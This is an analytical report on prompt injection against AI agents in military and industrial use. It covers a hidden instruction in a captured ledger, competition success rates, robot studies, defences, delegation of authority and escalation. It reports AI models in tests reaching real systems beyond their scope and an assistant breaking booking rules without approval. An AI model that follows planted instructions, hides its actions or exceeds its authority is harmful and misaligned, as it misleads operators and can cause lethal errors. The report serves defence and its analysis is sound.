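In direct injection, the attacker is a user who types the instruction into the system. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people mostly attacked chatbots they were using themselves, to get around the rules or reveal hidden instructions. An attacker can do more harm through an assistant that has power over other people's property. *Are Chatbots A Backdoor To The Next Big Hack?* (Madgula, 2026) reports that attackers took over several high-profile Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant in the first week of June 2026. An outsider would need a stolen account or an accomplice to do something similar to an assistant on a closed military network.

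Indirect injection removes that obstacle. The attacker plants text where a model is likely to read it, without ever using the target system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced and named the technique in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and applications they had built for the purpose.

An attacker can leave instructions for an AI model on a public web page until a search retrieves them, email them to someone whose assistant reads their mail, or trick a user into pasting them into a prompt. The instructions can be invisible to a person looking at the page, or hidden in an image. A short passage can also make the model fetch longer instructions from elsewhere. Armed forces that collect open-source reports, receive messages from outside and search captured computers are exposed to most of these methods.

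Greshake and colleagues point out that injection takes less skill and money than planting a backdoor, and needs almost no knowledge of the model. The attacker may not have to script the details, because in the demonstrations a model that had read a planted claim sometimes ran further searches to find evidence for it. If an application has a memory, the instruction can also make the model save a copy there that affects later sessions, much as a planted entry can persist in a shared document store.

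### A hypothetical case: the captured laptop

Suppose soldiers capture a laptop holding 4,000 files in a language that few of their analysts read. An AI assistant translates and summarises the files and lists the military sites they mention. One file is a fuel ledger whose author expected the enemy to capture it. The author has added a passage in white text on a white background, meant for any language model that processes the ledger.

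When the assistant reads the ledger, the passage enters the same sequence of text as the analyst's request. Suppose the passage works and makes the model leave out one fuel depot and describe a clinic as a headquarters. The summary is fluent, refers to real files and does not mention the passage. The analyst has no particular reason to open the ledger, and would see only fuel figures if they did.

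If the author had only written in the ledger that the clinic was a headquarters, the model would have compared this claim with the other 3,999 files, and the summary might have mentioned that some of them contradicted it. An injected instruction can suppress the contradiction, because the model that has read it also selects what the analyst will see from the other files. If the software summarises each file separately, the instruction may corrupt only the summary of the ledger, unless that summary carries the instruction into the next stage.

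Greshake and colleagues expected manipulated summaries to be most dangerous when users cannot easily check them, for example when the source is very long or in a foreign language, and captured material is often both.

The ledger's author also faces serious difficulties, because they do not know which model will read the file, how the software arranges its input, or whether the enemy will use a model at all. They never see the summary, so they cannot improve a passage that fails. But trying takes very little effort, and the author could put a passage in every file, though that would make it more likely that someone finds one.

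So far the assistant can only write summaries, which can cause harm only if a person believes them. If it could also add entries to a target database or redirect a drone, the passage could trigger those actions without a reader being deceived first.

### The 2026 competition

The best evidence on how often such attacks succeed comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3 percent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

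The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent used software tools, worked on computer code or operated a screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and must use it to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary. This scenario resembles the fuel ledger case.

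To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent both take the harmful action and hide it from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a second judge scored whether the agent's final reply contained any sign of it. Nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of these tests.

Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count only attempts in which the model both took the harmful action and hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16 percent of attempts but hid it in only about half of those cases. The most resistant models took the action in 1 to 3 percent of attempts. An attacker who wants an analyst to trust a false summary needs concealment. It matters much less if the action is immediate and irreversible, and in that case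 the rates for the action alone are the better guide.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. The competitors could see the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas the ledger's author would know neither. But the competitors had only one turn to deceive the agent, so they could not build up an attack over several exchanges. The rates may also leave out some attacks that worked, because an attempt counted as a success only if the competitor submitted it for judging.

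The models date from 2025, and most ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Newer models may resist attacks better. The organisers later reran 2,679 successful attacks. Of these, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison overstates the improvement, since some of the attacks were included because they had worked on the older model.

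The reruns also showed that attacks carry over from one model to another. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, and one family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An adversary could therefore develop attacks on a commercial model and use them against a military system they had never seen. RAND's researchers similarly found that pictures designed to fool a substitute image classifier also fooled the original.

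### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A success rate of 0.5 percent sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50 percent after 139 attempts and 95 percent after 598. Against the weakest model, where the success rate is 8.5 percent, it passes 50 percent after eight attempts.

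Real attempts are rarely independent. If the ledger's author copies the same passage into 200 files, a model that ignores it in the first file will probably ignore it in most of the others, so the true chance that at least one copy works could be much closer to 0.5 percent than to 63 percent.

Some systems may also be much harder to attack than others, even when they use the same model. Competitors beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. Suppose that only 35 percent of systems can be attacked successfully. To keep the average success rate at 0.5 percent, attempts on those systems must succeed about 1.4 percent of the time. Two hundred attempts on one system chosen at random then have about a 33 percent chance of at least one success, a little over half the chance if all systems were equally vulnerable.

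When the organisers reran attacks that had succeeded against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. An attacker who has found a working text therefore has a much better than 0.5 percent chance of succeeding on the next attempt. The most dangerous attacker may be one who fails hundreds of times in private, on a copy of a similar model, and sends the real target only a text that has already worked.

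David C recommends logging a model's inputs, outputs and use of tools, because attackers will probably have to refine their methods and their failed attempts may expose them. This helps only if the organisation reviews its logs. If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding and a 2 percent chance of exposing the attacker and ending the campaign, the chance of succeeding before exposure is at most 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 2), or 20 percent, however many attempts the attacker makes.

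### Robots that follow planted text

The competition measured what agents did with software, while *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, August 2026) examined whether a model that accepts a planted instruction also gets a robot to carry it out. The researchers ran 252 trials in a simulated kitchen, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini controlled up to three robots doing chores such as putting food in a fridge. They planted text telling the robots to break a mug and an egg, or to put a knife in a microwave and close the door. The text was added either to the task itself or to the robot's observations, as though the robot had read a notice on the wall.

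The researchers counted the harmful steps the model attempted separately from those the simulated robot completed. In the trials with one robot and the shorter goal, the model attempted 47 percent of the harmful steps on average and the robot completed 45 percent. The simulator blocked an action in only one trial, because the robot did not meet a physical condition for it, such as holding the object or being within reach.

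Almost all the protection in this system therefore came from the model's own refusals. Nagaraja and colleagues assumed there were no safety filters, and nothing else checked the model's choice before the robot moved. The study is good evidence that ordinary control software does not stop a harmful command by accident. It is weak evidence of how often a real robot would complete one, because the simulator let a robot slice an egg it had already broken and did not model fire or injury.

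Longer sequences of actions were harder to cause. Across the three styles of wording tested on both goals, text in the robot's observations achieved an average of 63 percent of the two-step goal, but only 15 percent of the four-step one. This may be somewhat reassuring where an attack needs a long chain of physical actions, but less so where one false entry in a target list would be enough.

In 10 of the 80 trials in the first set, the robot achieved the harmful goal and also finished its chores, so a supervisor who checked only whether the work was done would have noticed nothing wrong. Robots working in teams did this more often, in 13 of 30 trials.

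The planted text could also affect robots whose own observations did not contain it. In tests with two robots, text in the first robot's observations led the second to take harmful actions in all five trials, but in only three of five when the researchers repeated the experiment. Text given to the second robot never affected the first. The software combined both robots' observations into one sequence, starting with the first robot's, and the model chose the first robot's action before the second's.

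Giving each robot its own call to the model stopped the spread in all five trials of the standard attack. A more carefully written text still got through in one of five trials, through the robots' shared memory. The percentages are rough because there were so few trials in each condition and only one small model was tested. But an agent that combines reports from several military units in one prompt could have the same weakness.

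### How well model-level defences work

Developers can train a model to keep to the user's task when outside text contains other instructions. The competition results suggest that this training matters a good deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attackers succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. Across all the models, general ability had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with resistance. An armed force therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be better at resisting prompt injection.

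Developers can also add protection around a model without retraining it. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods on 629 cases of indirect injection in simulated offices, banks and travel services. Against an undefended agent, six of the seven styles of attack succeeded only 2 to 4 percent of the time, while the seventh succeeded 45 percent of the time. The table shows how some of the defences performed against the seventh style, and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

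| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 85.0% |
| Warning the model about planted instructions | 46.8% | 82.5% |
| Repeating the user's task after the outside text | 17.6% | 90.0% |
| Filtering with a separate detection model | 3.6% | 40.0% |
| Marking outside text so that it looks different | 0.3% | 62.5% |

The warning did not help. Repeating the task caused little disruption, but about one attack in six still succeeded. The two strongest defences in the table disrupted legitimate work more. The filter cut the number of completed tasks by more than half, and a headquarters under pressure might well switch it off. Marking the outside text gave better protection with less disruption, but the agent still completed about a quarter fewer tasks. The filter was almost useless against direct injection, where more than four attacks in five still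 succeeded.

Ying and colleagues' own system, AgentVisor, uses a second model to check each action the agent proposes. This model receives the user's request and a tidied record of earlier steps, but not the outside text, so an attacker cannot easily give it instructions. Attacks succeeded 0.65 percent of the time on average, and the agent was only slightly less useful. But like the judges that Ge tested against poisoned document stores, AgentVisor checks actions rather than facts, so it would probably miss the false summary of the captured laptop.

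Ying and colleagues tested only a fixed set of handwritten attacks. A determined adversary would study the defence and adapt, and Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily beat defences with a previously reported attack success rate of zero. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

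A wider review supports his caution. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers and found no defence that did well on robustness, cost, coverage and ease of scaling all at once. Stronger protection consistently took more time and computation, which is a problem for armed forces that adopted these systems largely for their speed.

David C therefore puts more weight on limiting what the system can do through fixed controls outside the model. He recommends a rule, proposed by other developers, that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. If an armed force applied this literally, an assistant reading captured documents would have no more privileges than the enemy who wrote them.

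### Warnings and evidence from military use

Defence officials have known about the general weakness for some time. Alvaro Velasquez, a programme manager at DARPA, said that large language models were "a lot easier to attack than they are to defend", according to The Washington Times (2023). He was talking about attacks in general, including ones that bypass a model's safety rules.

The most direct public warning about injection came in November 2025, in Aliya Sternstein's Defense News article *Military experts warn security hole in most AI chatbots can sow chaos*. Current and former officers told her that adversaries were likely to use injection to steal files, distort public opinion or otherwise turn a chatbot against its users. Liav Caspi, a former member of the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit, compared a compromised model to "having a spy in your ranks". He has a commercial interest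 in the problem as well as experience of it, because he co-founded a security company that had recently found such a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot.

The demonstrations in the article all involved commercial products. In one, a researcher hid commands in a document about horses, and when asked to analyse it, OpenAI's Atlas browser replied with an unrelated slogan. The Copilot flaw might have let an attacker steal emails. Microsoft had also reported that adversaries were increasingly using methods such as prompt injection, but the article gives no example of an adversary using it against an armed force.

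The US Army has spent at least $11 million on Ask Sage, a tool that restricts which Army data a commercial model can reach and isolates that data from outside sources. Caspi likened an injected model inside such a system to a spy who cannot leave one room. The isolation helps protect against data theft, but it does less to protect an analyst who asks the model for a summary, because an injected model can still produce a false one.

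Civilian infrastructure may be less well protected. Andre Slonopas, a Virginia Army National Guard member who uses Ask Sage, told Defense News that he trusted the Army's defensive tools, but not those of nuclear power plants and manufacturers, largely in poorer rural areas. A utility whose AI assistant reads maintenance reports and suppliers' emails could face the same kind of attack and have far fewer people to notice it.

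No prompt injection against a fielded military system appears to have been publicly confirmed. Adversaries may have found it too difficult, since they usually cannot see the system or learn whether an attempt has worked. But an armed force that discovered a successful injection would probably classify it, and one that had been deceived might not know. The Mack Institute researchers note that a model misled in this way cannot identify the source of the problem or warn its users. To detect the injection afterwards, investigators would need a reason to look for it, the original documents and a record of everything the model read.

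## From a corrupted output to a real action

A false summary of the files on a captured laptop does harm only if a person or software acts on it. A person may believe it and give an order, as when an officer approves a strike on a clinic that the summary mislabelled as a headquarters. Software may also act on it directly, for example by sending a drone to a new search area or opening a valve.

How often an officer adopts a corrupted recommendation depends largely on how well reviewers catch false advice. If software carries out the output, there may be no reviewer. The damage then depends on what the software has permission to do and on any physical safeguards in the equipment it controls.

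One operation can involve both routes. An officer might approve a plan, then leave agents to settle details such as which unit to move or which sensor to query.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using powers that the attacker lacks. The problem is much older than prompt injection. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) traces the name to an incident at Tymshare, a company that let customers share its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run, and users could tell it which file to write its debugging output to.

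The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept statistics on how people used the programming language and where the company kept its billing file. Ordinary users had no permission to change the billing file, but if a user named it as the place for debugging notes, the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system's check allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that file. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, trace the problem to the compiler holding some permissions on behalf of the user and others on behalf of the company. The check did not distinguish between them.

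The incident convinced Hardy that computers needed capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging notes would then have to give the compiler a token for the chosen file, and someone without access to the billing file would have no token for it.

This remedy is less complete for a language model, because an attacker can influence much more than a file name. An agent with a token for one target list cannot edit any other list, but planted text could still make it add a false entry to the one it is allowed to edit.

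*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a modern version. An organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and, for convenience, gives it broad access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments with the agent's privileges. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

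In another of ASD's examples, an employee asks an agent to install security updates and clean up the firewall logs. The employee isn't authorised to delete those logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. Both cases are hypothetical, and tighter permissions would have prevented much of the damage. But restricting an agent's permissions also makes it less useful, which gives organisations a reason to grant too much access.

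### How authority passes between agents

The problem grows when an agent delegates work to other agents. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that solving prompt injection would leave much of this problem unsolved. Even if nobody could trick an agent with planted text, a system would still need rules for how much of a person's authority each agent receives. Tallam works for an AI vendor, Kamiwaza AI, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument does not depend on any product.

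Tallam sets several conditions. Each agent's authority should have limits that an auditor can check, and authority should not accumulate as agents delegate. The permission of the person who started the work should be necessary for each later step but not sufficient for it. One simple rule that meets these conditions is

Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ ∩ Dₖ ∩ Aₖ

Here Eₖ is the set of things agent k may do in this task, Eₖ₋₁ is what the person or agent delegating to it may do, Dₖ is what they choose to pass on, and Aₖ is what agent k may ever do. The symbol ∩ means that a permission must appear in all three of the sets Eₖ₋₁, Dₖ and Aₖ.

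Suppose an intelligence officer may read imagery, read signals reports and task drones. The officer's planning agent passes on permission to read imagery and task drones to a collection agent, whose own account allows both and also lets it edit the target list. Under the rule, the collection agent may read imagery and task drones but may not edit the list. If the system checks only the collection agent's account, the agent can edit the list on behalf of an officer who has no authority to do so, which makes it a confused deputy.

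Military permissions also depend heavily on circumstances. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that proposes two unit reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Software may treat these as the same kind of action. Richard and colleagues warn that the system will use whatever authority its tools give it, even if no commander has explicitly granted that authority.

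Permission can also expire or change while agents are working. Tallam describes three times when a system could check it: when the task starts, each time an agent uses a resource, or before the system delivers the result. Checking only at the start is easy, but an agent may keep acting after an officer has withdrawn permission. An agent that takes ten actions a second could take up to 3,000 actions before a five-minute permission expires. Tallam therefore favours checking at each use and letting a permission expire after a set number of actions. However, a task may then stop halfway, which could be dangerous during an operation.

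Limits on an agent's individual steps may still miss the combined effect of those steps. Tallam cites an experiment in which attackers split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts and succeeded in 71 percent of cases across 14 business scenarios. This is one reason to limit what agents can do in total as well as at each step.

### Gaps in the record of approval

After a harmful action, investigators need to know who approved what. According to Tallam, they must be able to establish who started the work and what authority that person had at the time, which agent delegated to which, what data each agent used, and which results the agents combined. A list of individual software calls would not answer all these questions.

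ASD identifies several ways this information can be lost. Agents may start secondary tasks or create further agents without operators seeing it. Each agent may keep only part of the record, and the logs can be so long and repetitive that staff struggle to find the important entries. Investigators cannot rely on rerunning the task, because the same prompt can lead to different actions.

A complete log may still be misleading. If an officer approved a plan at 09:00 and an agent moved a unit under it at 14:00, the log might list the officer as the approver of the move. That is accurate only if the plan the officer saw included the move. To be useful, the log would have to include the version of the plan that the officer approved and every later change. ASD also recommends running agents in separate environments from which they cannot write to the logs, so that a manipulated agent cannot erase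 the evidence.

### How one agent's false output misleads others

Richard and colleagues describe a planning system that receives a campaign objective from a commander and develops possible plans over a long period. It delegates supplies, strike options and intelligence collection to three subordinate agents, and a coordinating agent combines their outputs into complete plans. The system keeps its planning history and changes its priorities as the situation develops, without a person telling it to.

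Suppose an adversary plants a report that an air defence battery has left a valley. The collection agent accepts the report, concludes that the valley needs no further surveillance, and reassigns the drone that might have found the battery. The strike agent plans a flight route through the valley, and the supply agent places a fuel point there. The coordinating agent receives outputs from three agents that all treat the valley as safe, but all three relied on the same false report.

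By this stage, the original claim may be hard to recognise. The coordinating agent might receive only a flight route and a fuel point, with no mention of the report both depend on. Richard and colleagues write that an error "gains authority from each agent that relays it". They also describe a related problem in which each subordinate agent's output is sound, but the outputs assume different timetables or positions for the same forces. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this.

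In a conventional headquarters, the intelligence, supply and strike staff discuss the plan with each other, and a supply officer might ask when anyone last saw the battery. Richard and colleagues point out that this checking disappears when a coordinating agent takes over the discussions. But human staff also pass on errors, as the outdated record of the school in Minab seems to show. An armed force could also keep the discussions and use agents only to prepare for them, though this would be slower.

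The arrangement of the agents affects how far an error travels. As with combined sensors, extra checks help only if they do not all fail together. If three agents each have an independent 30 percent chance of noticing a false claim, they let it through about 34 percent of the time, but if all three check it against the same planted report, they let it through close to 70 percent of the time. Agents built on the same model may also miss the same errors, so adding more of them may help less than expected.

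Some armed forces might put a checking program at each handover. Richard and colleagues note that such a program can catch a badly formed message or a value outside the permitted range. It would miss a well-formed message that is false, which is also the weakness of the judges Ge tested. If the checker is a language model, an attacker may be able to mislead it too. In research that Richard and colleagues cite, model judges accepted failed work as successful up to 90 percent more often when an agent's written reasoning was altered but its actions were unchanged.

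Correcting the error is also difficult. Deleting the planted report does not remove the flight route, the fuel point or the entries in the planning history that depend on it. To find these, the system would need a record of which later outputs used the report. Richard and colleagues warn that damage can accumulate before the correction reaches every copy.

The planning system is hypothetical, and Richard and colleagues ran no experiments themselves. They cite one in which a malicious user obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. The user combined the models deliberately, so the result is only indirect evidence about military planning, but it suggests that testing each agent separately is not enough.

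### Overreach without an attacker

The Hugging Face break-in was one of several such incidents in 2026. AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing reached real systems outside the tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute also reported unsanctioned behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?* These were cybersecurity tests, so they are better evidence that agents can exceed their scope than of how often a planning or supply agent would.

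In a more ordinary case that appeared in August, an AI assistant reserved gym classes for its user earlier than the booking rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. ASD (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the assistant could not undo it. The harm was small, but a check of the result alone might have missed it because the assistant had completed the requested task.

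Ordinary software faults can also widen an agent's authority. Tallam describes a business AI platform that was supposed to restrict each user's session to one workspace. When the restriction failed to load, the platform continued with wider access instead of refusing the request. Another part of the platform reported success even though the restriction was missing. Engineers found and fixed these faults during normal development. An attacker who found such a fault first could use it without manipulating a model.

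### Industrial control systems

In power stations, waterworks and factories, software can cause physical effects without an order from a person. A sensor measures something such as pressure or water level, and a controller continually compares the readings with a target and sends commands to a pump, valve or motor.

For example, a controller might set the speed of a pump that fills a water tank using

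speed = K × (target level − measured level)

where K determines how strongly the pump responds. If K is 50 percent of full speed per metre, the target is 4 metres and the sensor reads 3 metres, the pump runs at half speed. It slows as the tank fills and stops at 4 metres. If someone falsifies the reading so that it stays at 3 metres, the pump keeps running at half speed and the tank may overflow. The controller has worked exactly as its engineers intended.

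Older controllers use fixed rules like this one. AI adds other ways to affect the process, depending on where a plant uses it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance divides a plant into standard levels.

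| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Detecting faults, balancing loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, including operators' screens | Warning of early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that analyse data and improve workflows |

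According to CISA, language models mostly work at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. A prompt injection at these levels could affect a valve only through a person or a network connection. That separation is useful but may be shrinking, because suppliers are building AI into industrial devices, some of which need an internet connection.

### Falsified readings that agree

Sensors can fail, so many plants compare their readings with each other. Suppose flow meters show 150 cubic metres of water entering a tank each hour and 50 leaving. If the tank has a floor area of 50 square metres, the level should rise by 2 metres an hour. If the level sensor shows no change, it contradicts the flow meters, and the software can raise an alarm.

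This check works only if at least one accurate reading conflicts with the false ones. If an adversary also falsified the flow readings so that equal amounts appeared to enter and leave, they would be consistent with a steady level, and the software would detect no error while the real tank filled up. The check can establish only that the readings are consistent with each other, not that any of them is true. Software that monitors a power grid by looking for measurements that do not fit the rest has the same limitation.

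An anomaly detector based on machine learning may not catch false readings, because it learns what normal operation looks like and a consistent set of false readings may look normal. An AI system that uses these readings to recommend a new pump setting would then give advice that suits the false readings rather than the plant's actual condition.

Falsifying several readings consistently is much harder than falsifying one, because the adversary needs access to more of the plant and has to understand how its measurements relate. A gauge outside the network can also expose the deception. CISA advises training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sources, including temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. If something prompts an operator to look into the tank, they can discover that all the readings on the screen are wrong.

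### Interlocks and manual operation

An interlock is a safeguard that blocks or forces an action under fixed conditions. A float switch can cut power to a pump when water reaches a certain height, whatever command the controller sends. A relief valve can open at a set pressure without any software. These safeguards may prevent a corrupted recommendation from causing an explosion or flood even if the operator and the control software both accept it.

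Engineers design an interlock for a particular hazard, so it may not stop a harmful command that keeps the equipment within its physical limits, such as one that reduces a town's water supply. An interlock that reads the same falsified sensors as the controller may fail along with it. The adversary may even want to trigger the interlock, because shutting down a turbine protects the machine but could endanger people who depend on its power.

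As another fallback, staff who no longer trust the AI can switch it off and return to conventional automation, or operate valves and breakers by hand. This works only if the plant has kept the older controls and enough people who know how to use them. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode those skills. Staff also need time to act, and in a fast process the damage may occur before they notice anything wrong.

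These safeguards give many industrial plants an advantage over a military targeting system. Engineers can often define a safe condition in advance, such as a stopped pump, and build equipment that returns to it automatically. Physical equipment can detect excess pressure, but a targeting system has no comparable device to detect that a building on its target list is a school.

### Government guidance on industrial AI and agents

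In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners ask operators to consider first whether they need AI at all, since an established tool may do the job with less risk. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. They want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. Advice from an AI system that cannot control equipment can go through the plant's existing process for approving changes.

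The guidance is more cautious about AI that changes control settings directly, because problems may escalate before operators notice them. It recommends safety thresholds and alternative sensors that trigger human intervention, and a way to return to conventional or manual control. It also favours arrangements that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in. This last measure works even if the AI system has been completely deceived, because the system has no direct path to the equipment.

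The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures on how well its measures work. It also does not explain how a person can usefully approve a command that the plant needs within a fraction of a second. When commands are needed that quickly, fixed limits and interlocks probably matter more than approval of each action.

Six agencies from five of the same countries published the guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026). Its central advice is stricter than the advice for industrial AI in general. ASD and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and should not be able to change their own privileges.

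They also propose different kinds of approval according to the stakes. Several agents could jointly approve an action of moderate importance, while a high-stakes action would also need a person's approval. Agreement among agents is weak protection if they all rely on the same false report, as in the example of the valley. A person who saw only the agents' conclusions could be misled in the same way, but could at least ask for evidence from elsewhere.

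On 24 July, ASD (2026) published further guidance for organisations that use agents to defend their networks. It calls for explicit limits on what agents may plan and do, and for ways to interrupt them and reverse their actions. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* lists human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions among the recommendations.

Military practice already seems to go beyond the May advice. The US National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, helped write it. Less than two months later, the department announced Agent Network, whose agents will search intelligence systems and give commanders target options. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, because the agents need access to sensitive systems. The department could argue that preparing options is low-risk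 because a person orders each strike, but a false option could still lead to a lethal decision.

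## How a manipulated system could escalate a conflict between states

If a false target option leads to a strike on another country's forces, that country's government will see the missile and the casualties but not the planted report or spoofed signal that led to the strike. It may also have very little time to choose a response. Manipulating one side's AI system could therefore distort the decisions of both governments.

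RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which its European branch wrote for the UK Foreign Office, is one of the few studies devoted to this danger. According to the study, work on AI and strategy has mostly considered systems that function well and paid little attention to what happens when an enemy disrupts them. It analyses five scenarios and concludes that governments should treat such attacks as a risk to strategic stability as well as a technical problem. RAND's companion study, *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage by using force, for example by striking first.

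### A hypothetical case: the supply ship

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a tense dispute over a strait. A uses a decision-support system to track B's ships. Someone broadcasts false identity messages and plants a forged port report, and the system classifies one of B's supply ships as a missile vessel about to fire and recommends a strike. A's officer has two minutes to decide, sees that several sources agree, and approves a missile strike that kills 40 sailors.

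B's commanders know that their ship carried no missiles, but they cannot know what A's officer saw on the screen. To them, A has killed 40 people without provocation. A's government may not yet know that its officer was wrong, and may announce that it has prevented an attack. B will probably think this is a lie, and A may think the same of B's protests.

An ordinary malfunction could have led to the same strike, but an attacker can choose the moment, and would do best to wait for a crisis, when B is most inclined to assume the worst. The attacker might be a third state or an armed group that wants A and B to fight. It might even be B, if B meant only to confuse A's tracking system and did not foresee that this would make its own ship look like a threat.

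### Why tampering is hard to distinguish from a fault

A's investigators would start with a wrong label but could infer little about its cause from it, because the unfamiliar conditions of a naval crisis could have led the system to make a mistake without any manipulation.

They would then look for the inputs that produced the label. The false identity messages would be strong evidence of deception if A had kept them and could show where the ship really was. A backdoor would be harder to find, because the planted training material could be in a supplier's files.

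Proof of tampering would still not identify the culprit. Armed forces now depend on commercial cloud services, satellites and undersea cables they do not control, and RAND finds that this complicates attribution and crisis management. An intruder can also work through computers in another country or imitate another group's methods.

In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Kunertova (2026) also expects investigators to have difficulty telling interference from failure. She argues that AI-enabled military systems are becoming so complex that accidents will be a normal part of their operation. Regular genuine faults would make an attacker's interference easier to hide.

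When the evidence is ambiguous, the conclusion depends heavily on what the investigators suspected beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, gives

odds of tampering after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | tampering) ÷ P(evidence | fault)

Suppose the evidence is three times as likely if someone tampered with the system as if it failed on its own. An analyst who initially put the chance of tampering at 5 percent should raise it to about 14 percent, while one who started at 50 percent, perhaps because a hostile fleet was nearby, should raise it to 75 percent. Two governments could therefore study the same evidence and disagree in good faith about whether tampering was likely.

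They may also have to respond before anyone has finished the analysis. RAND ran seven two-hour games, called *Infinite Potential*, between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players acting as American policymakers faced a Chinese influence campaign that escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and what to do. The games did not involve a manipulated military system, and a short exercise can't reproduce a real intelligence investigation. But having to work out whether a model had been corrupted would probably have slowed the players further.

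### Why the state that fired may get the blame

If a manipulated AI system causes state A to fire a missile at state B, the missile is visible evidence against A, but the evidence of manipulation is inside A's computers. B has little reason to believe A's claim that someone deceived its system, because a government that had ordered the strike might say the same thing. Suppose B thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A's leaders ordered the strike. B expects them to deny ordering it 90 percent of the time if they did, and always if they did not. After hearing the denial, B should still put the chance at about 57 percent.

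A could offer its logs and the model for inspection. But this would show B how the system works and show other adversaries how to deceive it, so A has reason to withhold evidence that might clear A. B might also suspect that A had forged the logs. Actions that would set back a real aggressor, such as grounding the system or pulling ships back, would probably be more convincing than a statement.

States already face blame for strikes in which the role of AI is disputed or no person chose the victims. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports that the United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike on the school in Minab. This uncertainty has not shifted responsibility to anyone else. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three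 Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. Few people would excuse Russia because no Russian had selected the victims. Neither case is known to involve anyone manipulating an AI system, so they are evidence about blame but not about how likely manipulation is.

Kunertova is more concerned about false excuses. She expects adversaries to describe deliberate AI-enabled attacks as an "accident" or "loss of control", and advises NATO not to adjust its red lines in response. This would prevent aggressors from using such claims to escape the consequences. But if every state adopted the same policy, a government whose system really had been manipulated would have almost no way to avoid retaliation.

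### Credibility and the advantage of attacking first

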